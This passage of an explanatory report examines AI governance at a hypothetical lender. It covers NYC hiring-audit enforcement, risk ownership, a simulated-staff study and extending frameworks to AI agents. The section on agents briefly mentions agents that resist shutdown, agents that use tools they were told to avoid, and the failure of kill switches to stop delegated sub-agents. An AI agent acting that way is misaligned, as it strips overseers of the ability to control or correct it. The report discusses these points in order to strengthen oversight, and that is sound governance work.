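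Even among the published audits, none explained its tables well enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. The reports also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups concerned each made up less than 2% of the data. The city's rules allow this, and it avoids unreliable figures, but most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

### Enforcement and the law's current status

The city relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. In June 2025, the agency's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to make up for this.

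Six months later, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025, which suggests that the low number of complaints meant very little. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem in 32 published bias audits. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits and judged enforcement to be ineffective. Like the staff at the technology company, the agency's staff had a written procedure, in this case a formal enforcement workbook, but did not follow it when they decided whether employers had broken the law. They also did not consult the city's technology office, though they could have.

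The law remains in force, and enforcement will probably become stricter. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints correctly, train staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* reported that the agency had gained money, staff and a research and analytics division under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. His AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 article in The Chief, a newspaper that covers the city's workforce. WilmerHale and DLA Piper, which both predict stricter enforcement, advise companies on compliance and so have a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the extra staff make their prediction plausible.

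A stronger agency could catch careless audits and employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt. But outsiders still won't know why an employer has published nothing unless exempt employers have to declare and explain their exemption. The hypothetical lender could avoid this ambiguity by publicly listing all 60 systems, with each one's risk tier and a sentence on why it did or didn't receive a full assessment. Readers could then distinguish a system the lender judged low-risk from one it never considered.

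### What disclosure costs

Employers that stayed silent in New York may understandably have feared lawsuits. Publishing a fault gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue over it, and *Null Compliance* notes that no US federal body had offered employers protection for audits they conducted under a local law. Such protection would encourage publication, but if it were too broad, rejected applicants could have proof of discrimination and no remedy. A reasonable compromise might give employers a fixed period to correct a fault they had disclosed themselves, without cancelling the claims of people the fault had already harmed.

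Publication can also make documents vague. An engineer might write in an internal register that the scoring model rejects seasonal workers twice as often as other applicants with the same repayment record. Before publication, a lawyer might change this to "performance may vary across populations", which is true of almost any model and doesn't help staff work out what to fix. The lender would do better to keep its working register internal and publish a fixed set of figures every year, such as error rates by group, the number of appeals and the share that succeed. Fixing the set in advance prevents managers from publishing only the good results. A court may still order the lender to produce the internal register in a lawsuit.

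The lender has legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Fraudsters would benefit if it published exactly how it detects forged payslips, and figures for a very small group could reveal facts about individuals. But neither reason justifies withholding the overall rate of successful appeals. The lender should have to justify secrecy item by item and show the withheld material to a regulator or auditor who must keep it confidential, much as some AI developers share confidential material with outside evaluators.

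Disclosure is useful mainly because outsiders find faults that insiders miss, as journalists did with Amsterdam's Smart Check. Managers who know they must publish an error rate also have a reason to reduce it first. These benefits depend on readers with the time and skill to use the information, so the lender should present its annual figures mainly for regulators, journalists and debt advisers.

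Notices to applicants need more care, because a well-meant notice can discourage the people it should help. *Null Compliance* cites research in which equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. A short letter that gives a refused borrower the main reason for the decision and the name of someone who can review it will probably be more useful than a table of impact ratios.

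## Giving someone the responsibility and authority to act

At the hypothetical lender, a loan officer who passes the usability test can find out who to tell when the assistant invents a debt. The test doesn't show whether the person they tell can do anything about it. Unclear accountability was the leading complaint in the Munich workshops but is not one of the five criteria, so an organisation has to check separately whether each serious risk has someone with enough authority to deal with it.

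### Four jobs around one risk

Dealing with a risk involves four jobs: noticing the problem, owning the risk, stopping or changing the system, and checking that the other three happen. At the lender, loan officers are the most likely to notice that the assistant's summaries are wrong. A manager owns the risk, which means deciding how to treat it and answering for the result. A director may hold the authority to restrict the assistant or switch it off. An auditor who reports to none of these people checks their work.

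The person who owns a risk can sensibly also have the authority to stop the system, because they can then act without asking someone else, but another person should check their work. A common mistake is to name the engineer who maintains a system as the owner of all its risks. The engineer who maintains a lending system can change its settings, but she can't change how loan officers work or tell a sales director to accept slower decisions.

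NIST's Playbook, a set of suggested actions that accompanies its framework, recommends defining escalation paths for passing concerns to someone with more authority. It also suggests recording who will receive concerns about a system and whether they have "authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". Whether they have this authority is probably the most useful question to ask about anyone named in a risk register. The organisation still has to work out the answer, and Jafari Meimandi and colleagues criticise the NIST framework for giving little guidance on assigning responsibilities across organisational boundaries.

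The EU AI Act also requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary skills, training and authority, although *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that people disagree about what this entails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, says an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately by designating people, training them and giving them a place in its structure. If the lender only tells all 120 loan officers to use their judgement, it has made nobody responsible for the assistant.

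Ownership is harder to settle when an AI system acts on its own. According to *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026), a harmful action by an AI agent may involve the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the owner of a tool it used and the manager who approved it. The usual chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed does not cleanly resolve who owns the problem. An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by naming one owner for each system before anything goes wrong. The owner can then act at once and investigate the cause later.

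### Risk owners, lines of defence, audit and ethics boards

Naming a risk owner is the simplest way to assign responsibility, yet many organisations don't do it. Even among the AI developers compared in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), only Microsoft explicitly designates risk owners.

Large companies often add the three lines of defence, a model that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies. The first line is the managers who provide a product and manage its risks. The second line, usually risk and compliance staff, gives them expert help but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which independently examines the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors. At the lender, these would be the head of lending operations, the risk team and the internal auditors.

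The lender probably has these three lines already. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 96% of those at financial institutions said they had implemented the model. Its popularity says little about whether it works. Schuett found no high-quality studies of its effect on risk, and critics have identified several weaknesses:

- Companies often reward first-line managers for profit more than for caution.
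- Second-line staff may be too close to those managers, or may lack the expertise to challenge them.
- The second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.
- With several groups in charge, each can assume that another is dealing with the problem.

There is slightly more evidence for internal audit. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, though their perception may be wrong. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) adds that companies commonly implement the three lines poorly, so it is important to divide the checking work clearly. An annual audit can show that warnings went unanswered, but internal audit is too slow for emergencies, so someone else has to respond to the warnings.

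An ethics board is better suited to contested questions, such as whether the lender should score people by postcode at all. It can include outsiders, and its members have time to consider objections that no test can resolve. A few boards can make binding decisions, but many can only advise. Members can resign in protest, which can embarrass the company but also removes the people who objected. In June 2022, nine members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

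A small organisation may not have enough staff for three separate lines. NIST acknowledges this and describes a practice that needs fewer people, called effective challenge, in which experts question important decisions and have the authority and standing to change them. In a firm of 20 people, this could mean that one senior colleague from outside the project must agree before a launch.

### An experiment with simulated lending staff

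*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) examines what happens when people at different levels of a lender apply the NIST framework to the same problem. The language model GPT-5.5 played all four roles: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and a system owner, who represented the staff closest to daily use.

The two AI systems were much like the hypothetical lender's. One was a machine-learning model that scores the risk of a loan, and the other was a language-model assistant for underwriters, the staff who assess loan applications. Each role faced three hard cases with each system:

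- a borderline refusal with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, with no clear cause and nobody clearly accountable
- staff who had drifted from the intended workflow and relied too heavily on the system

This gave 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, and the researchers generated five responses for each, or 120 in total. Every prompt included the NIST framework and asked the model to address the problem, say who had the authority to act, connect its response to the risk and state the limits of what it could do. A language model scored each response in a separate step.

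The scoring distinguishes governance activity, such as policies, dashboards and committees, from governance value. Activity has value only if it makes the organisation better at governing the system, for instance by helping people see a problem, assign responsibility, reach a decision or correct a fault. A monthly report on the assistant gains value when someone who can change the assistant's use reads it and acts. To count as reducing risk, a response also had to describe a concrete way the action would make harm less likely or less severe.

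"Fit" concerns the system in use, meaning the AI model together with the workflow, people, habits and supervision around it. A framework fits fully if the system has a stable purpose, its actual use still matches that purpose closely enough for people to interpret and govern it, and the sources of risk, the evidence and the means of correction all lie within the area being governed.

In all 120 responses, the simulated staff understood the problem, turned the framework into sensible work for their own role and identified who was responsible for what. But the scorer judged that only 57 responses produced governance value and only 22 plausibly reduced risk. Role made a very large difference to governance value:

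| Simulated role | Responses with governance value |
|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

The type of system had almost no effect on governance value but a clear effect on fit and risk reduction:

| Result | Scoring model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Full fit | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
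| Plausible reduction of risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to where the risk arises. A scoring model has thresholds, validation results and error rates that staff can monitor and adjust. Much of an assistant's risk comes from how underwriters read its text and how far they rely on it, so correcting the model may not fix the problem. For the assistant, 19 responses had governance value but did not fully fit, and none of them plausibly reduced risk.

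The case about overreliance on the assistant had the most discouraging result. The framework fitted fully in 16 of 20 responses, perhaps because the case drew attention to the workflow. Seven responses had governance value, but none plausibly reduced risk.

### How much the simulation proves

The researchers limit their claims to the scored responses and say they did not set out to predict how real staff would behave. This caution is justified because the definitions produce part of the result. An executive has authority by definition, and the scoring gives full credit only to work that connects to authority. The gap between 30 of 30 and 3 of 30 therefore mostly reflects where authority lies in an organisation, and doesn't show that real system owners fail nine times out of ten.

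Several of the measures also moved together. In every role, the counts for governance value were the same as those for "governance translatability", which measures whether work can move between levels and reach someone with authority. Simons and Broniatowski warn against treating the two results as separate findings. No response reduced risk without also having governance value, but this was almost bound to happen because the scoring defines risk reduction as a further step after governance value.

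The scorer was a language model and may have been biased toward the way executives talk about risk. The 120 responses also came from only 24 prompts. The very small p-values show that GPT-5.5 responded consistently to those prompts, not that lenders behave this way.

Simons and Broniatowski consider the test conservative, because the simulated staff knew their organisation unusually well and still often failed. That is fair as far as knowledge goes, but the simulation could still make junior staff look more powerless than they are. A real system owner can telephone a director she knows, bring an ally to a meeting or try again next week, while the simulated one had only a single written reply.

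Field research supports the finding about authority. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of AI practitioners. More than 120 mentioned that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Many also described leaders resisting the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. A Stanford HAI policy brief (2023), based on interviews with 25 AI ethics practitioners, reports that individuals promoted AI ethics without institutional support and that frequent reorganisations disrupted their work.

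Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that high-risk projects in the group of more than 50 business units often had no single escalation path. Units sometimes dealt with incidents themselves and told nobody else, so other units could not learn from them.

The same research contradicts the simulation's other main finding, that the framework was easy to understand. More than 120 of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners often lack the expertise and training they need, even when responsible AI is part of their job. Giving people authority without training them would therefore solve only part of the problem. The simulated staff also engaged with every problem they were given, whereas the real practitioners Nahar and colleagues observed largely ignored the assessment templates.

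The field evidence has its own bias. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and people who work on responsible AI may blame their difficulties on a lack of support from above. Executives might describe the same disputes as reasonable decisions about a limited budget. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so the research provides little evidence on whether giving someone stop authority prevents harm. The situation may also be improving, since Deng and colleagues report that recent studies describe more steering committees and oversight boards, and clearer mandates for the people doing the work.

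### Following one warning through the lender

Suppose a loan officer at the hypothetical lender sees colleagues copying the assistant's reasons for a decision into applicants' files without checking them. Of the 120 officers, 30 do this. If all the officers share the 40,000 applications a year equally, these 30 handle 10,000 of them, or 40 per working day. The assistant's reasons are wrong 5% of the time, so an average of two applicants a day have a wrong reason in their file.

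The lender's framework could set a deadline for each step between the warning and a change in the workflow:

| Step | Who acts | Working days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report the copying, with three examples | Loan officer | 1 |
| Check 50 recent files | Head of lending operations, as risk owner | 3 |
| Challenge the findings and rate the risk | Risk team | 2 |
| Decide what to change | Director of lending | 1 |
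| Make officers write their own reason before they see the assistant's | Engineers and team leaders | 3 |

If everyone meets the deadline, the change takes 10 working days, and another 20 applicants get a wrong reason in the meantime. Internal audit can check a few months later whether the copying has stopped.

The warning could stall at the first step if it has to go through a team leader whose bonus depends on fast decisions. The loan officer should be able to send it directly to the risk owner, with protection against reprisals. The warning could also stall if it goes to the engineer who maintains the assistant. She would find the software running normally and close the report, since she has no authority over how loan officers write up their decisions.

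Even a conscientious risk owner could dismiss the warning after checking the files. About 12 of the 50 files would contain copied reasons, but on average fewer than one would contain a copied reason that is wrong. An owner who looks only for wrong reasons has a 53% chance of finding none. The owner needs to look for copying, for example by comparing the files with the assistant's drafts.

The longest delay is likely to come when the warning needs a decision. If the director refers it to a committee that meets every three months, the warning may wait another 60 working days. That would bring the total to 70 working days and 140 affected applicants, even though nobody has refused to act. The framework can prevent this by letting the director decide between meetings and by automatically sending a warning to the next level when someone misses a deadline. The loan officer should also hear what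 happened, because people who get no answer may not report the next problem.

The director also needs options less drastic than switching off the whole assistant. In the earlier example, a day without it costs the lender 30,000 euros. Even if the two applicants given a wrong reason each day lost 600 euros each, as the wrongly refused applicants did, their losses would total 1,200 euros. Different people bear these losses, so comparing the sums can't settle the matter, but few directors would switch off the whole assistant for this. Someone who can only stop a system will often leave it running, so the framework should also give named people the power to take smaller measures, such as disabling the drafted reasons or changing the order of work.

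Some faults justify stopping everything. If the assistant shows one applicant's bank records to another, a manager on duty should be able to switch it off immediately and explain the decision to the director afterwards. The lender should accept in advance that some of these stops will be unnecessary, because if it punishes a manager for one mistaken stop, the others will learn to wait for permission.

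### Authority without knowledge of daily work

The simulated executives did well partly because each prompt described the problem. A real director of lending might see only a monthly report showing that decisions have become faster since the assistant was introduced. The copying could be one reason they are faster, so the report would make the problem look like a success.

A director who doesn't know the work may also choose a remedy that fails. For example, she might require officers to tick a box saying that they have checked each reason. Officers who already copy the reasons would probably tick the box without checking, and the files would contain false evidence that the control works. Loan officers could have predicted this, so the lender should ask a few of them to try any change before it takes effect.

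The formal chart may not show who influences the decision. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) examines the people with the power to decide on AI tools in public agencies, and describes those decisions as shaped by networks of power relations. *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector through AI-driven Algorithmic Decision-Making* draws on 30 interviews in a large public institution and reports tensions among operational managers, organisation-wide analysts and increasingly influential in-house analysts. A manager may keep the formal right to decide but depend on an analyst to explain what the system is doing. An assessor should ask the manager who supplies that information and whether anyone else can check it.

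The lender can give its director better information without much extra work. She could read ten randomly chosen files every quarter and spend an afternoon watching loan officers use the assistant. When a warning reaches her, it should include the officer's original message, because each person who summarizes it along the way may make the problem sound milder.

The lender could also give some authority to people closer to the work, as NIST suggests when it advises management to delegate power and resources to each appropriate level. The head of lending operations could then change the workflow without the director's approval, which would save a day or, if a committee is involved, several months. But she also has targets for how quickly her officers process applications, so she might choose the fix that slows them least. If the risk team thinks the fix is too weak, it should be able to object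 straight to the director.

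## Extending the framework to new systems and new risks

Even if the director of lending has full authority over the hypothetical lender's assistant, a framework written for software that drafts text gives her no rules for software that sends letters. Hohma and colleagues wanted frameworks to be extendable, so that an organisation can add a risk, a technology or a legal duty without rebuilding the whole document, but said little about how to do this.

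### Features that make a framework extendable

Dividing a framework into a core and separate modules makes it much easier to extend, provided the core refers to each module by name and doesn't copy its text. For example, if a lender's core only tells staff to follow the current fairness module, they can replace that module without editing the core, but if the core repeats the module's thresholds, they have to find and correct every copy.

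Each module also needs a date and a version number, and assessors should record which version they used. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a system passed the current rules or an older, weaker set.

A yearly review is too slow for some changes. If the lender reviews its framework every January and the assistant gains new powers in February, the old rules stay in place for 11 months. The framework should name the events that trigger an immediate review, such as a new law, a serious incident, a supplier replacing its model, or a system gaining the ability to act. Someone has to watch for each of them. The engineer who connects the assistant to the letter system will know about the change before anyone in the risk team, so she should report it.

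Staff also need somewhere to report a risk that fits no category. An "other" heading in the register is enough if a named person reads the entries every month and decides whether to add a category. Without that heading, a loan officer who notices something odd will probably put it under an existing category or leave it out.

The last feature is a default rule for systems the framework doesn't cover yet. Until someone has written rules for such a system, the lender could let it read and draft, but not send, pay, delete or change anything.

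### AI agents as a test

AI agents are systems that plan and take actions over several steps with little supervision. They are a good test of whether a framework can be extended, because checking their outputs one at a time misses much of the risk. Suppose the lender's assistant misreads a payslip, changes the applicant's recorded income, requests a new score and sends a refusal letter. Each step after the first is correct given the one before, so an assessor who saw only the letter would find nothing wrong. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends assessing the whole sequence of actions and starting with explicit limits on an agent's autonomy.

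NIST has added the least for agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that NIST's framework does not define agentic AI separately and covers agents under its general definition of an AI system. Agents therefore clearly fall within the framework, but staff get no instructions specific to them. As of June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page listed a profile for generative AI and a plan for one on critical infrastructure, but none for agents, although NIST has a separate initiative on agent standards. The generative AI profile gives little help with agents. According to *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), organisations still have to design their own register of agents and way of removing an agent's access.

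Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote a separate framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as building on a general AI framework from 2020. The first version came out on 22 January, and version 1.5 followed 118 days later, after feedback from more than 60 companies. In version 1.5, IMDA advises organisations to prefer limits built into the software over written instructions, because an agent told to avoid a tool might still use it if it has access. Both versions recommend human approval before an agent edits sensitive data or sends communications, the two powers the lender wants to give its assistant.

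Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a profile in February 2026 that extends the NIST framework to agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes its main recommendations:

| | NIST | Singapore, version 1.5 | Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Nothing specific to agents | The least access the task needs, usually for a limited time, and no more than the authorising person has | The least access needed, with stricter oversight at the top two of six levels of autonomy |
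| Identity | Nothing specific to agents | A unique, verifiable identity on a central list, tied to a person, department or supervising agent | Identifiers that trace an agent's actions, which organisations may tie to a real person or company |
| Stopping | A general outcome on deactivating systems that don't perform as intended | Procedures for taking agents offline, and a halt when one attempts unauthorised access | Automatic full or partial shutdown at set triggers, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards against agents that resist |

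The Berkeley profile has the most detail on stopping an agent, but it may not be enough. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises checkpoints that depend on thresholds, such as a number of calls to other software, because an agent may have taken the important decisions before it reaches the threshold. This is a fair objection to those checkpoints, but the profile, by PPC Land's account, also calls for checks on an agent's plans before it carries them out and for human approval of external communications. The critique also points out that shutting down an agent doesn't stop other agents it has passed tasks to, which is a harder objection to answer. It promotes its author's catalogue of 48 controls as well, and readers should judge those controls separately.

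How long these additions took depends on when agents came into common use, which has no agreed date. PPC Land cites McKinsey data showing that job postings related to agentic AI rose by 985% from 2023 to 2024. Counting from January 2025, the Singapore framework took a little over 12 months and the Berkeley profile about 13. Counting from October 2025, when Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, gave its staff two coding agents, they took only three and four months. For comparison, NIST published its generative AI profile 20 months after the release of ChatGPT.

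An organisation can extend its own procedures faster than that. IMDA describes how the pharmaceutical company MSD sorted agents into five levels by how independently they can act. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, those at the middle levels go through MSD's existing impact assessment, and those at the highest need further review and technical enforcement of the rules while they run. By default, MSD confines agents built into other companies' software to that software. MSD supplied this account, which describes the design but doesn't show whether it prevented any harm.

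### AI tools that nobody approved

A framework can also miss a system because the people in charge don't know that staff use it. In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) rated how well five general frameworks cover ten causes of security failure in public bodies. The five were the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and three frameworks for cybersecurity or IT governance. On a scale of full, partial or none, they rated all five "none" for staff use of unapproved AI tools, often called shadow AI.

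The problem is probably common. In 2023, the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to enter sensitive data into generative AI tools, but many were already using them. Salahuddin and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by UpGuard, a security company with a commercial interest in high figures. It found that more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms.

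The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and some details are unreliable. For instance, the researchers credit the NIST framework with an "Explain function" that it doesn't have. But the result for unapproved tools is plausible, because these frameworks mostly deal with systems that an organisation has chosen to build, buy or use.

The hypothetical lender has 60 systems on its list. If a loan officer pastes payslips into a free chatbot, that is a 61st system in use, and none of the review triggers will detect it. The lender could give staff an approved tool for the same task, let them report other tools they use without being punished, and apply its default rule to whatever they report. It could also check its network for traffic to known AI services, though this would miss an officer using her own phone.

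### How the EU AI Act can grow

The EU can extend the AI Act in three ways without passing a new law. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, if they belong to an area already on the list and are at least as risky as the uses there. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block the addition. The Commission can also issue guidelines on interpreting the Act. These are quicker to change but don't bind the courts. Finally, standards bodies can revise the technical standards that help providers comply.

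The Commission can't add a new area to Annex III by itself. The Act also classifies the uses listed there mainly by purpose, so a system doesn't automatically become high-risk when it gains the ability to take actions. If the lender's assistant starts sending reminders about missing documents, its legal category will probably stay the same even though it can now do more damage. The lender therefore needs its own rule that a change like this triggers a new risk review.

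Larger changes require an amendment, as with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and negotiators agreed on it on 7 May 2026, less than three months before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Dhiman gives the new dates, shown here beside the original ones:

| Provision | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
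| Duties for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| New bans aimed at AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also adjusted the grace periods for transparency and watermarking duties. A company that had copied the August 2026 deadline into several policies had to correct each one, whereas keeping legal dates in a single module reduced the update to one line.

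The delay is also a reason to keep legal dates separate from the controls. The lender's scoring model wrongly refuses 200 people a year, so postponing work on it for the extra 16 months would lead to about 267 more wrong refusals.

### Giving the lender's assistant the power to act

Suppose the hypothetical lender wants its assistant to send letters to applicants and change their records. If the lender has a single fixed policy, it has to rewrite that policy and five documents that repeat parts of it, such as the training handbook and the assessment form. Five department heads review the draft one after another, and the board approves it at its next quarterly meeting.

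If the framework has a core and separate modules, staff write one new module on AI systems that take actions, then update the assistant's risk record and the loan officers' guide. The board has already delegated approval of modules to the risk team, the data protection officer and the director of lending.

| | Single fixed policy | Core with modules |
|---|---|---|
| Documents to write or change | 6 | 3 |
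| Approvals | 6 | 3 |
| Days to write the main text | 10 | 10 |
| Days for reviews, at 4 each | 20 | 12 |
| Average days waiting for the board | 30 | 0 |
| Days to update other documents, at 2 each | 10 | 4 |
| Total working days | 70 | 26 |

The modules save 44 working days, but 30 of those come from not waiting for the board. A lender with a single policy could save the same 30 days by delegating approval, so delegation matters more here than the structure of the document. The board should set limits when it delegates, such as a rule that no module may include software that refuses loans without a person's decision.

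Speed matters less if the lender has a default rule. Suppose the assistant would send one letter for each of the 40,000 applications a year, or 160 per working day, and 1% would contain a serious mistake. If a team switched on the new powers before the rules were ready, applicants would receive about 112 faulty letters in 70 working days, or 42 in 26. Under the default rule, the assistant drafts the letters and loan officers check and send them. With 120 officers, each would check one or two letters a day, which takes little time and should catch many of the mistakes.

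For the module, the lender could follow the example of Dayos, a software company whose agent handles internal IT requests. IMDA reports that Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA reports cost savings but no error rates.

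If the lender applies the same questions, it might let its assistant correct an applicant's phone number, require approval for every letter, and forbid changes to recorded income or debts. The assistant should have its own account so that its changes can be distinguished from the officers' in the log. A manager should be able to disable sending without disabling drafting. The lender should also keep the old value of every record and hold approved letters for an hour, because it can't recall them once they are posted. Before launch, staff should instruct the assistant to change someone's income and confirm that the software blocks it.

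### The cost of frequent change

An extendable framework can change too often. Suppose the lender adds a question to its screening form about whether a system can act by itself, and the number of flagged systems rises from 9 to 13, though the systems may be no riskier than before. To find out how much of the increase comes from the new form, the lender can screen all 60 systems once with both versions, which would take 120 extra hours.

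Changes also take up staff time. If each of the 120 loan officers needs half an hour to read an update, monthly updates take up 720 hours a year and quarterly ones 240. Officers may also stop reading monthly notices, so the lender should save minor changes for a quarterly update and send only urgent ones at once. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the new version recommends procedures for managing changes to agents because even a small change can have large effects in complex systems.

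Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who can entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but can leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A lender faces a smaller version of this problem and can reduce it by giving a module based on limited evidence an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it.

The most serious danger is that a series of updates can hide a loosening of the rules. The lender might first require approval of every letter, then of one in ten, then only of refusals. Each step could look sensible, but together they remove most of the supervision.

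A revision can also remove material for reasons unrelated to evidence about risk. NIST states on its page for *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) that it is revising the framework, and that the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Because NIST discloses this, a lender can decide in advance which parts of the 2023 version to keep.

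The best protection is a dated record of every version that gives the reason for each change, who approved it, and whether it makes the rules stricter or looser. IMDA's new version begins with a table of its main changes, which is more than many frameworks offer. But the table omits the stricter rules on identity and permissions, so a company that relied on it would miss them. IMDA also updated the document on 5 June without changing the version number, so two companies can both follow "version 1.5" and have different texts.

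The reasons for changing a rule have to be specific enough for someone to challenge. "Updated to reflect best practice" would fit almost any change. A better reason for no longer requiring officers to approve routine letters would be that they had corrected only 3 of the last 5,000. Even that could mislead, because officers who have stopped reading the letters will also correct very few. IMDA recommends monitoring both how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. If most officers approve a full-page letter within two seconds, the low number of corrections is no reason to loosen the rule.

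## Keeping the framework working over the long term

A control can weaken while the document describing it stays the same, as when loan officers approve letters without reading them. Long-term orientation, one of the five criteria, calls for continuous monitoring and updating, which should prevent this. Staff have to keep watching systems after release, which is slow work that rarely seems urgent. Managers have to keep the organisation's commitments when these become expensive, but the people who find a commitment inconvenient are often the ones who can rewrite it.

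### What to watch after launch

A model can get worse without anyone changing it. If a large local employer closes, or a new kind of short-term contract becomes common, the hypothetical lender's scoring model will receive applications unlike those it learned from. The assistant's supplier may also replace the underlying language model, and loan officers may come to rely on it in ways nobody planned. Errors alone would reveal these changes late, so the lender should watch four things:

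| What to watch | Measure | Who reviews it | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | A second officer checks 400 decisions a month | Risk team | Six wrong refusals in a month, or a clear rise over a longer period |
| Complaints | Complaints and appeals, sorted by cause | Head of lending operations | Three with the same cause in a month |
| Data | Share of applicants with irregular income or missing documents | Data scientists | A change of three percentage points in a month |
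| Use | Share of files that repeat the assistant's wording | Risk team | More than 10% of files |

Each trigger needs a response that staff have agreed on in advance, such as checking more files or turning off the assistant's drafted reasons. Otherwise the reviewers will spend the first weeks after an alarm discussing whether it matters.

The lender can get figures on data and use sooner than figures on errors, because software can count every application. If it receives about 3,333 applications a month and normally refuses 20% of them, it would notice a rise to 22% within a month. Staff would then know to investigate, though the rise wouldn't show that any refusal was wrong, since applicants may be poorer than before. For the assistant, staff could keep 100 test cases with known answers and rerun them whenever the supplier changes its model.

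There is little research on how well organisations do this monitoring and review. Ziosi and colleagues left it out of their survey of open problems to keep the scope manageable. Some evidence comes from what the largest AI developers promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 developers' published policies. Nine scored 10% or less for having a process to find new kinds of risk after release, and six scored 10% or less for checking that their safeguards still work.

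Even scheduled monitoring can be late or poorly done. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, the AI developer Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of model tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic prompting techniques, so they could have understated what the model could do. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

### How long a rise in wrong refusals can stay hidden

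Suppose the share of applicants whom the lender wrongly refuses rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, or from 200 people a year to 320. The number of randomly chosen decisions its staff must check to detect this is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With rates of 0.005 and 0.008, n is about 5,050 checks. At 400 checks a month, the lender needs 12.6 months to complete them, during which it wrongly refuses about 126 additional people.

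The estimate of 5,050 checks is optimistic because it holds only if the lender knows the old rate exactly. If the lender has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs about 11,300 checks before the change and as many after it. Reviewers' mistakes also increase the number needed. If they wrongly object to 1 in 200 correct decisions, the lender needs about 9,400 checks instead of 5,050, even when it knows the old rate. A second officer can find a misread payslip but can't tell which refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender still needs its small sample of approved applicants whom the model would have refused.

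The monthly trigger of six wrong refusals would sometimes detect the rise sooner. It has roughly an even chance of detecting it within six months, but it would cause a false alarm in about 18% of years in which nothing had changed.

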